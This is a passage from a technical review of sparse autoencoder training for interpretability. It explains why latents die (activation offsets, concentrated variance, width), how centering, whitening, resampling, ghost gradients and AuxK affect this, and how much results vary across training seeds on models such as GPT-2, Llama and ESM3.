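A wider autoencoder does not solve the problem. At $\gamma=5$, doubling the width to 16,384 raises $t_k$ to 2.66 and the number of live latents from about 480 to 580, so nearly all the added latents start out dead. Evaluating on a million tokens instead of 100,000 also makes little difference, lowering the share of latents dead by ReLU at $\gamma=5$ from 19.7% to 17.1%.

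Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on untrained autoencoders for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead share was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and its predicted dead share of 98.4% is close to the 98% they found. The fit is worse where the signals have heavy tails. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some latents predicted to be dead.

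Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from language models, and those models all have roughly 400 million parameters or fewer. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence about the models that interpretability researchers most often compare.

The offset is present on nearly all tokens, but massive activations can hide it because these few, very long activations inflate $\sigma$. Scaling a token's activation does not change which latents rank highest on it, so Simon and colleagues scale every token to the same length before computing $\gamma$. On GPT-2, this multiplied the measured $\gamma$ by 2.5 in the median layer.

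### Which latents recover during training

Training can eventually undo the damage, because the autoencoder's bias can learn $\mu$ and cancel the shifts. Simon and colleagues studied how long this takes on synthetic activations, each combining 5 of 100 known directions with a constant offset. They could set $\gamma$ to any value by changing the offset.

A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it revives only if something else changes. Latents that are dead by TopK can revive when other latents shrink. The latents with the largest shifts first grow until they reproduce the mean, then shrink, which lowers the threshold and lets others rank among the $k$ largest. At $\gamma=20$ this process took about 200,000 updates, and freezing the bias made almost no difference.

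Latents that are dead by ReLU can revive only as the bias moves toward the mean. When the experimenters froze the bias, none of these latents revived. The bias needs more updates to reach a more distant target. Active latents also slow it down, because they learn to reproduce the mean faster and leave little error for the bias to correct. At $\gamma=20$ the bias learned about 99% of the mean within 120,000 updates when everything else was frozen, but only 87% in a million updates of normal training.

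The delay grows with $\gamma$. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 updates. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50–70% after 2 million updates, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead. Two million updates of 4,096 examples each use about 8 billion examples, 16 times as many as Karvonen and colleagues used for SAEBench.

Some latents also die during training. The shrinking that lowers the TopK threshold pushes other active latents below zero, and these then depend on the bias too. At $\gamma=20$ the new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at 30 or more they offset nearly all. AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, prevented most of these deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. It helped less at higher values because it did not make the bias learn faster.

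How many dead latents recover during training depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start out dead on each. But the mean activation has a length of about 80,000 on AlphaFold3 and 500 on ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. Scaling down AlphaFold3's activations by a single constant should make it easier for the bias to reach the mean.

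### What centering repairs

Starting the bias at the center of the activations removes the shifts before training begins. On a middle layer of ESM3 with a $\gamma$ of about 8, Simon and colleagues found that about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and 25% with AuxK. With centering, almost none were dead at any point. A centered autoencoder with 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

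The center has to be close to typical tokens. If one token in 100 has a value of 3,000 in some dimension and the rest have 0, the mean is 30, and subtracting it moves the other 99 tokens from 0 to −30. Something similar happened in one layer of ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. Centering on the arithmetic mean increased the dead share at initialization from 55% to 89%. Centering on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, reduced it to zero. The two centers were nearly the same for 15 of the 19 models, including GPT-2, so massive activations do not always cause this problem.

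Not all researchers center the activations. Gao and colleagues do, as described earlier, but Wang and colleagues start the bias at zero, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same with unprocessed activations from Pythia-70M. Two groups could therefore compare the same two models and find different gaps between them, because an offset in one model's activations would matter only without centering.

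An offset does not make activations less sparse. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the concepts on each token unchanged, and an autoencoder needs only a different bias to make exactly the same errors as before. The synthetic experiments support this. Each activation combined 5 of 100 directions at every $\gamma$, and at $\gamma=40$ the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest learned direction was 0.38 without centering and 0.97 with it. So when a high-$\gamma$ model has more dead latents and lower fidelity, the cause is a real property of the model, but the gap is not evidence that the model lacks sparse structure.

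### When a few directions hold most of the variance

On Evo1, a genome model, centering reduced the share of latents dead at initialization only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so the size of a latent's signal depends almost entirely on how well its direction lines up with those four. Most of the 64 largest signals come from the best-aligned latents, and many other latents never rank among the 64.

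Whitening addresses this by rotating the activations onto their principal components and scaling each component to the same variance. It left no latents dead at initialization on any model that Simon and colleagues tested. But it changes the task, because a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance now counts equally in the loss. To compare fidelity, researchers would have to convert the reconstructions back to the original space, where an autoencoder trained on whitened activations might still score worse because its training gave less weight to the high-variance directions.

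Wang and colleagues propose active-subspace initialization, which projects the latents' random starting directions onto the top principal components (768 of 4,096 by default) and leaves the activations unchanged. All latents then start in the subspace that holds most of the variance. This barely helped on Evo1, where a single component still dominates within those 768. The method left few latents dead only when the projection kept one or two components, so that all 8,192 latents started on a single line or plane.

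An autoencoder can also have few dead latents because it is less sparse than intended. JumpReLU autoencoders on centered activations from Evo1 and AlphaFold3 had no dead latents, but their L0 was above 640 when the target was 64.

Concentrated variance is harder to correct for than an offset because it affects the fidelity score as well as training. As the Qwen-2.5-7B example showed, an autoencoder that reconstructs a dominant direction well gets a very low total FVU. A model with concentrated variance could therefore have more dead latents and still appear easier to reconstruct.

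Both research groups measure concentration by effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which equals $r$ if $r$ directions have equal shares. Simon and colleagues calculate the shares $p_i$ from the variances, while Wang and colleagues use the square roots of the variances. For two directions with variances of 100 and 1, the first method gives 1.06 and the second 1.36, so their figures aren't interchangeable. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. For the language-model layers in their comparison, it was between 20% and 46%.

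### Dead latents on language models

Simon and colleagues used one middle layer each of GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large in the runs where they had no dead latents on any language model. Dead latents therefore can't explain a gap between those three models under that recipe. But in other layers they tested, the share of latents that were dead before training was 3.6% on Pythia-70M, 10.3% on Pythia-410M and 32.7% on GPT-2. The Pythia figures are well below the 38% and 50% dead in the 10-million-token runs described earlier, which suggests that an offset was not the main cause in those runs, although the layers and widths were different.

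Wider autoencoders trained on language model activations can have many dead latents. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of about 2 million latents were dead with $k=32$ when they did nothing to prevent this. At that width and $k$, the average latent activates only once in about 65,000 tokens.

A difference in autoencoder width can therefore be mistaken for a difference between subject models. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies autoencoders to two embedding models used for medical search, BGE and Gemini. With $k=64$, 5% of latents were dead on BGE and 29% on Gemini, but the Gemini autoencoder was three times as wide. With $k=256$, the Gemini autoencoder's average latent was active slightly more often than BGE's at $k=64$, and only 4% of its latents were dead.

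Attention outputs provide the clearest counterexample to the idea that dead latents hardly matter on language models. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B and found these dead shares:

| Layer and site | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
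| 15, residual stream | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

They attribute the difference to effective rank, which is about 60% of the dimension for attention outputs and 90% for the residual stream. They found the same pattern in Llama Scope (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a public set of autoencoders for every layer of the model. There, the attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs had lower effective rank and more dead latents than the other sites.

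But effective rank can't explain everything in the table. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23 (3,611 and 3,634), yet at an L0 of 32, 45.7% of latents are dead at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23. Wang and colleagues don't establish the causal mechanism. An offset in the activations could be part of the cause, because their autoencoders' bias starts at zero.

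Their tests also allow a comparison between two language models of the same dimension, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows normalized squared errors for attention outputs at an early and a late layer of each model, with the share of dead latents in parentheses.

| Layers | Initialization | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | standard | 0.329 (79%) | 0.312 (58%) | 0.016 |
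| 7 and 8 | active subspace | 0.289 (16%) | 0.285 (under 0.1%) | 0.003 |
| 23 and 26 | standard | 0.213 (47%) | 0.301 (50%) | −0.088 |
| 23 and 26 | active subspace | 0.201 (0.1%) | 0.281 (2%) | −0.079 |

At the early layers, Llama had more dead latents and a higher error, and the new initialization removed about four fifths of the gap. At the late layers, about half the latents were dead on both models. Reviving them helped both models by similar amounts, and Llama's advantage shrank only from 0.088 to 0.079, so dead latents are unlikely to be the main reason for the late-layer gap. Differences in text may explain part of it, because Wang and colleagues used different text for each model.

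## Initialization and methods for reviving dead latents

Centering the activations helps when an offset causes dead latents, but latents die for other reasons too, especially in wide autoencoders. Dead latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so researchers either choose initial weights that keep latents alive or update dead latents by some other means. Either remedy can change the fidelity gap between two language models, because it helps more on the model whose autoencoder would otherwise have more dead latents.

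Early large autoencoders had many dead latents. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in an autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Gao and colleagues used a different initialization and an auxiliary loss for their own 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, and only 7% of its latents were dead. Up to 90% were dead in the GPT-2 small tests mentioned earlier, which used neither method.

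### Copying the decoder into the encoder

Gao and colleagues initialize the decoder directions at random and the encoder as the decoder's transpose, up to scale. Training then changes the two separately.

To see why this helps, take one latent with an encoder row $w$ of length 1 and a centered activation $x$. The latent's value is $a = w\cdot x$, which we can assume is positive. If its decoder direction is also $w$, the squared error is

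$$\|x - a w\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - a^2,$$

so the latent reduces the error before any training. If its decoder direction is an unrelated random vector $v$ of length 1, the squared error is

$$\|x - a v\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2a\,(v\cdot x) + a^2.$$

The middle term is zero on average, so the latent increases the error by about $a^2$. Making $a$ smaller is then the quickest way to reduce the error, and the latent may stop activating before training has given it a useful decoder direction.

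The effect adds up over many latents. Suppose an autoencoder has 131,072 random latents and $k=32$, and the activations have 768 dimensions, length 1 and no preferred direction. Before training, the squared error would be roughly 0.75 if each latent's encoder and decoder directions match, and 1.6 if they are unrelated. An autoencoder that outputs zero would have an error of 1. Gao and colleagues found that starting with matching directions substantially reduced the error of trained autoencoders with this width and $k$ on GPT-2 small.

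This method acts only at the start of training, so it can't revive a latent that dies later. It also doesn't cancel an offset in the activations.

### Resampling

Resampling replaces dead latents at a few points during training. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. List the latents that have not activated within a recent window.
2. Run the autoencoder on a sample of inputs and record the error on each.
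3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs at random, favoring those with large errors.
4. Point the latent's decoder direction and encoder row toward that input, and keep the encoder row short so that the latent starts weakly.
5. Clear the optimizer's running averages for the replaced weights.

Because resampling overwrites the weights, it can reset any dead latent, however negative its pre-activations were. But it doesn't guarantee that the new latent will survive or learn something distinct. If $\gamma$ is 15 and the mean hasn't been subtracted, two typical activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.996. Latents pointed at different inputs would then be nearly identical and mostly represent the mean.

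Resampling also disrupts the latents that were working. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) reports that squared error and the L1 penalty spiked after each resampling and took time to settle. When many latents were dead, resampling was a little like restarting training.

### Ghost gradients

Anthropic's interpretability team proposed ghost gradients in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. Without interrupting training, the method adds a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error $e = x - \hat{x}$. To compute this prediction, it replaces the ReLU with an exponential, so a dead latent with pre-activation $u$ gets the value $\exp(u)$. Because this value and its slope are positive even when $u$ is negative, both the latent's encoder row and its decoder direction get a gradient.

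The method can in principle reach every dead latent in a ReLU autoencoder, but it reaches some far more easily than others. A pre-activation of −1 gives a value of 0.37, while −10 gives 0.00005. Latents with pre-activations just below zero therefore make up most of the prediction, and those that an offset has pushed far below zero contribute almost nothing. Adam can enlarge the steps from small gradients, but only while those gradients are not negligible relative to its constant $\varepsilon$.

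### The AuxK loss

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues describe as similar to ghost gradients, also trains dead latents on the remaining error, but it uses only a limited number of them on each token. It takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations and computes their combined output $\hat{e}$. The full loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2.$$

Gao and colleagues typically set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the activation's dimension, such as 512 for GPT-2 small. The extra term increases computation by only about 10%, because both parts of the loss can use the same encoder output.

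They also found that training was not very sensitive to $\alpha$ or $k_{\text{aux}}$. Adam may explain the insensitivity to $\alpha$. A dead latent gets all its gradient from the auxiliary term, so $\alpha$ multiplies that gradient by a constant, which Adam largely divides out.

AuxK suits latents that are dead because TopK doesn't select them, since under AuxK they compete only with other dead latents. If 1.8 million of 2 million latents were dead, $k_{\text{aux}}$ were 512, and selections were spread evenly, each dead latent would train on about one token in 3,500. A typical live latent at $k=32$ would activate on about one token in 6,000, so dead latents would train more often than live ones.

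But an offset can make AuxK select nearly the same 512 dead latents on every token, so the others are rarely selected until those revive. If the auxiliary calculation also applies a ReLU, a latent that is below zero on every token gets no gradient, even when AuxK selects it. AuxK's weaker results at high $\gamma$ are consistent with this explanation.

A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, so one that works properly but activates only once in 20 million tokens would often count as dead. AuxK would then train it on the remaining error. Gao and colleagues therefore describe one activation per 10 million tokens as, in some sense, the minimum frequency of a latent in their autoencoders.

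### Three resamplings or a narrower autoencoder

The GPT-2 release shows how easily a revival method can be credited with the effects of other changes. Bloom had been training autoencoders with about 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens, with three resamplings, in around 20 hours. After changing the recipe, he trained autoencoders with about 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens in 3 hours. Explained variance, L0 and the subject model's loss with reconstructed activations were similar under both recipes.

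Bloom at first mainly credited ghost gradients, which removed the need to resample and wait for the loss to settle. However, he had also added learning rate warmup, started the decoder bias at the geometric median and halved the width. The day after publication, he added that his ghost gradient code mistakenly computed $\exp(\mathrm{ReLU}(u))$ instead of $\exp(u)$. For a dead latent, $u$ is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the exponential gives 1, whatever the input. Because the slope is zero, the faulty term could change a dead latent's decoder direction but gave no gradient to the encoder row, which determines when the latent activates.

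Even so, the released autoencoders had few dead latents in most layers:

| Layer | Alive | L0 | Explained variance | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 12.2 | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 18.8 | 98.07% | 3.37 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 33.1 | 95.77% | 3.44 |
| 6 | 100% | 49.7 | 93.90% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 100% | 71.1 | 92.05% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 100% | 59.2 | 93.30% | 3.57 |

GPT-2's own loss was about 3.3. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the later layers had few dead latents simply because the autoencoders were narrower. He also found that a correct version of ghost gradients reduced dead latents further. The halved width had hidden the bug, because the number of dead latents fell as he expected.

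The table also shows that a higher alive fraction doesn't imply better fidelity when the activations differ. Layer 0 has one of the lowest alive fractions but the best reconstruction. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer, so the penalty was effectively stronger in early layers, where activations are smaller. That probably helps explain the early layers' lower L0 and, in turn, their dead latents.

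### Revival late in a training run

A resampled latent can learn only during the rest of the run. If the three resamplings in Bloom's older recipe came after 250, 500 and 750 million tokens, latents replaced at the last one would have trained on 250 million tokens, less than the 300 million in his entire newer recipe. The gap in average activations per latent would have been even larger, because the older autoencoder was twice as wide.

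Learning rate decay further disadvantages latents resampled late in training. In a 500-million-token run whose learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last fifth, a latent resampled when the decay begins has 100 million tokens left. The learning rate averages half its peak over those tokens, so the latent can move only as far as it would in 50 million tokens at the full rate.

If autoencoders for two language models follow the same resampling schedule, the one with more dead latents can be further from recovery when training ends. Suppose the last resampling replaces 5% of the latents in model A's autoencoder and 50% in model B's. Half of B's latents have then trained for less time than the rest, and its autoencoder's loss probably spikes more. Stopping both runs soon afterward would make B look harder to reconstruct than it would after a longer recovery.

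A long run can leave enough time for training after the last resampling. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when they trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small for comparison, and tried intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 updates. If these intervals ran from the start of training, the last resampling came no later than update 100,000 of about 390,000, which left at least 74% of the run. The ReLU autoencoders generally had few dead latents, about as many as the TopK autoencoders or fewer.

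Ghost gradients and AuxK avoid sudden replacements, but they also need time to take effect. Bloom's code treated a latent as dead only after 5,000 updates without an activation, which would be about 20 million tokens with batches of 4,096 tokens. A run of only 10 million tokens, like the short Pythia runs described earlier, would end before Gao and colleagues' window could identify any dead latents, so AuxK would have no effect on it.

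### How much fidelity revival buys

Papers count dead latents much more often than they measure the effect of reviving them. The best measurement here is the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, in which AuxK roughly doubled the number of live latents on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B but lowered the error by only about 4%.

AuxK may achieve less than the count suggests because of how it trains latents. It can use 512 dead latents together to predict the error on a token, whereas TopK selects only a few dozen latents. A direction that helped slightly as one of 512 may not help enough to be useful as one of a few dozen once its latent is revived. This could also explain why Wang and colleagues got a lower error from their initialization than from AuxK, though they didn't test this.

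The GPT-4 formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the fidelity lost at other widths. The table compares the predicted error for the full width with that for the live latents alone, both at $k=32$.

| Autoencoder | Width | Alive | Estimated increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, no precautions | 2 million | 0.2 million | 0.06 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 12 million | 0.02 |
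| GPT-4, with AuxK | 16 million | 15 million | 0.001 |

These estimates apply the formula to other subject models and, for Claude, probably to another type of autoencoder. The formula overestimated the improvement on the Llama attention outputs, so dead latents could reduce fidelity less than estimated. Still, the estimates suggest that having 7% of latents dead has very little effect on fidelity, while having 90% dead could create a substantial gap between models.

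### AuxK on two embedding models

*Explanations that Transfer* also tested AuxK in its comparison of BGE and Gemini, and the results show how unevenly one revival method can affect two models. All the autoencoders already used matching encoder and decoder directions and a geometric median bias. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Embedding model | Width | AuxK | Dead at $k=64$ | Dead at $k=128$ |
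|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 3,072 | no | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | no | 29.4% | 14.1% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | yes | 0.4% | 2.0% |

At $k=64$, AuxK increased the number of live latents on Gemini by 41%, from about 6,500 to 9,200. Reviving every dead latent on BGE would increase its number of live latents by only 6%. Using AuxK for both models would therefore enlarge the Gemini autoencoder's effective width much more than the BGE autoencoder's, and any effect on the fidelity gap would partly reflect the widths chosen at the start.

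The researchers measured the benefit by how well the latents' values could retrieve relevant medical documents. On the training dataset, retrieval was about equal with and without AuxK. Of ten comparisons on other datasets, seven were about equal and three were worse with AuxK. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking.

This doesn't show that AuxK failed to improve reconstruction. The researchers trained the autoencoders for retrieval as well as reconstruction and chose each configuration by its retrieval score, so other settings may have differed too. The share of dead latents with AuxK is also imprecise because there were only three runs. At $k=64$, its 95% interval extends from zero to about 1.7%. But even the upper end is far below 29.4%, so AuxK almost certainly revived most of the dead latents.

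### Latents that are barely alive

AuxK doesn't always turn a dead latent into a useful one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million examples from their synthetic benchmark, which had a true L0 of 34. The autoencoders' L0 values ranged from 15 to 45. At an L0 of 15, the number of dead latents rose for BatchTopK autoencoders and especially for Matryoshka ones, even though both used an auxiliary loss.

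These latents activated only very rarely, whereas an average latent would activate on about 3,700 of every million examples at that L0. The auxiliary loss was therefore training the nearly dead latents much of the time without making them competitive with the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the autoencoders had settled into poor solutions that small changes to the weights could not improve.

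Barely active latents make the alive fraction a poor measure of effective width. A latent that activates twice in a million examples counts as alive on a sample that large, but it adds almost nothing to average fidelity. A histogram of activation frequencies for each subject model would show how many latents are barely active. Bloom also uses these histograms to look for latents that activate too often, which can greatly improve reconstruction but are usually hard to interpret. He found that weakening the sparsity penalty to keep latents alive tended to produce more of these overly active latents.

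### What has replaced resampling and ghost gradients

Recent recipes tend to either keep latents from dying or use a form of AuxK, depending on the type of autoencoder. For BatchTopK, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep AuxK but shrink the auxiliary term when few latents are dead. They also stop its gradient from passing through the main reconstruction, so that live latents aren't trained to lower the auxiliary loss.

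Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed AuxK more for Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full width. Ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent on the full autoencoder's error, but a dead latent among the first 128 should learn from the much larger error of those 128 latents. They therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each group, which reduced the number of dead latents and produced better autoencoders, mainly at low L0.

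ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty can often be trained without reviving dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the penalty gradually over the first third of training, used no auxiliary loss and had no problem with dead latents. Gao and colleagues had already replaced resampling with a penalty warmup over 5% of training for the L1 autoencoders they trained on GPT-4. At the start, a latent's random direction captures little of any activation, so a full penalty can easily switch the latent off. Raising the penalty gradually gives the direction time to become useful first.

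Matching Pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents in any setting of the synthetic benchmark. They have no separate encoder and choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose decoder direction best matches the remaining error. They explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the concepts' directions overlap more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, while the other designs explained less. Two sets of activations could therefore rank in opposite orders under Matching Pursuit and BatchTopK, even if neither autoencoder had dead latents.

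## How much results vary when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed

Training an autoencoder involves random choices, so two runs with the same recipe on the same subject model get slightly different scores and often learn quite different latents. Before attributing a difference in scores to the subject models, we need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Three sources of variation

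The initial weights are random, so each latent starts from a different direction in each run. The order of the training data is also random, which affects which activations share a batch and when the autoencoder sees them. The score also depends on the text used for evaluation, and some benchmarks make further random choices, such as which latents to examine. Only the initial weights and the data order change the autoencoder itself, so scoring one finished autoencoder many times doesn't measure the variation from training.

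The seed controls different things in different studies. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave every run the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. In most of the experiments by Delisle and Tan, one seed set both the weights and the batch order. They drew about 82 million training examples at random from a store of 5 million activations, so the seed also affected how often each activation appeared in training.

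Delisle and Tan fixed the batch order in a few experiments, so the effect of the initial weights can be roughly separated from that of the data order. On GPT-2, five runs that differed in both shared 46.5% of their latents on average, and five that differed only in initial weights shared 45.8%. The spread in FVU was also similar, at 0.00028 and 0.00034 respectively. Changing the initial weights alone thus seems to produce about as much variation as changing both, although five runs are too few to measure a spread precisely.

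Both sets of runs used the same 5 million activations, so they don't show how the results would change with a different sample of training text.

### How much fidelity scores vary

The table gives the spread that Delisle and Tan found in FVU outside the dominant direction. They label it as a standard deviation over seeds in some results and don't define it in others, where it is probably the same quantity.

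| Subject model | Autoencoder | Runs | Mean FVU | Spread | Spread relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TopK | 5 | 0.1406 | 0.00028 | 0.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | TopK | 3 | 0.2264 | 0.00015 | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 3 | 0.2085 | 0.00030 | 0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TopK | 3 | 0.3233 | 0.00839 | 2.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TopK, dominant direction removed | 3 | 0.2011 | 0.00056 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2 | JumpReLU, learned thresholds | 3 | 0.1634 | 0.00086 | 0.5% |
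| Pythia-1.4B | JumpReLU, learned thresholds | 3 | 0.2362 | 0.00045 | 0.2% |

For the TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, the smallest difference between models is 0.018, about 60 times the largest spread across seeds. A single run per model would almost certainly rank these three models in the same order.

Qwen-2.5-7B has a spread 28 times as large as Gemma-2-2B's. The different, smaller set of text used to score Qwen can't be the main reason, because the spread fell to 0.00056 on the same text once the researchers removed the dominant direction. A more likely cause is the tokens with massive activations, which make up only 1.9% of Qwen's tokens but account for about a quarter of the ordinary autoencoder's error outside the dominant direction. A run that happens to reconstruct these tokens badly can have a noticeably worse average.

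JumpReLU autoencoders don't fix L0, which adds another source of variation to their results. On GPT-2, L0 averaged 57 with a standard deviation of 1.4 across the three runs. In a separate experiment with TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, halving $k$ from 64 to 32 raised FVU from 0.149 to 0.183. At that rate, a change of 1.4 in L0 would shift FVU by about 0.0012, which is more than the whole FVU spread of 0.00086. Differences in L0 could therefore explain all of that spread. For autoencoders that don't fix L0, it makes sense to record it for every run and not just the average.

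Occasionally a run fails completely. One of the three Gated autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen ended with an FVU of about 2.4, far worse than always predicting the mean activation. If the other two each had an FVU of 0.3, the average would be 1.0. An average reported alone can therefore make a subject model look much harder to reconstruct than it is. The failure is obvious when each run's score is reported.

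### Loss recovered and the alive fraction

Chanin measured how much cross-entropy and the alive fraction vary with the training seed. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B for 300 million tokens, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested sets of latents the loss used at each update. He scored each run at nine checkpoints and divided the variance in every score into three parts:

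| Measure | Between variants | Between seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive fraction | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

These figures are shares of the variance, so they show how the seed's effect compares with the differences between variants, but they don't give a standard deviation that another researcher could reuse. A share that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, so the standard deviation of squared error between seeds was less than about a ninth of that between variants. For cross-entropy, the standard deviation between seeds was almost nine tenths of that between variants.

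Loss recovered should have the same shares as cross-entropy. For one subject model and one set of text, it is cross-entropy shifted and rescaled, because the loss without intervention and the loss after deletion are both constants. Measures based on the subject model's loss may therefore need more repeated runs than FVU does. In Chanin's tests, the variants' ranking by squared error was the same for all three seeds, and so was their ranking by alive fraction. Their rankings by cross-entropy agreed less well, with an average rank correlation of 0.73.

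The four variants were very similar, so the seed looks more important here than it would in a comparison of very different autoencoders. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variance between seeds. The alive fraction may also vary more under other training recipes, such as the one in the AuxK test on Gemini embeddings.

Several of the model comparisons in earlier sections have no repeated runs. The Pythia log had one run per condition, and Sun and colleagues used one ready-made autoencoder for each model. The rises in cross-entropy that Delisle and Tan reported also come from single runs. GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B were nearly tied on that measure, so another seed could easily put either one ahead.

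Training time is one reason for the lack of repeats. Chanin's 1.5-billion-token runs took about 12 hours each on an H100 GPU, so he used only one seed per autoencoder. The 300-million-token runs took about three hours each.

### How many latents recur in another run

Autoencoders trained with different seeds can have nearly identical fidelity even when their latents differ. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

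"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that two TopK autoencoders trained with different seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, including these two, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

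The autoencoder for Llama was also four times as wide, so the lower figure doesn't show that Llama's activations have a less definite structure. On Pythia-160M alone, Paulo and Belrose found less sharing with wider autoencoders and with larger $k$, and more sharing with longer training. Comparisons of sharing rates between subject models therefore need to account for these settings, as comparisons of fidelity do.

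The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of autoencoder. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK ones did, and ReLU still shared more when they controlled for sparsity. Delisle and Tan found the same pattern on GPT-2, where their ReLU autoencoders shared 75% of latents at an L0 of 60, compared with 46.5% for TopK at an L0 of 64.

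Latents that appear in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose used a language model to describe what activates each latent, then tested how well the description predicted activations on other text. Descriptions of latents found in both runs scored higher on average, but some latents found in only one also scored well. One of these responded to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal text, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and responded to something else. So each run seems to miss some concepts that another run finds.

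Using the same seed for every autoencoder can create agreement that wouldn't otherwise exist. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the *Gemma Scope* release started from the same seed. Latents in neighboring layers may therefore resemble each other partly because they started from the same directions.

### What the unstable latents contribute

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied recurrence with many more runs, training 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred either in nearly every run or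 in almost none.

This average is well above the 46.5% that Delisle and Tan found on GPT-2 with the same similarity threshold. Their autoencoders had only 3,072 latents, and wider autoencoders shared fewer latents in the Pythia tests, so based on width alone, their rate should have been the higher one. Other differences between the two studies, perhaps in the training text or the length of training, must matter more. A single sharing rate for GPT-2 is not very informative without the training settings.

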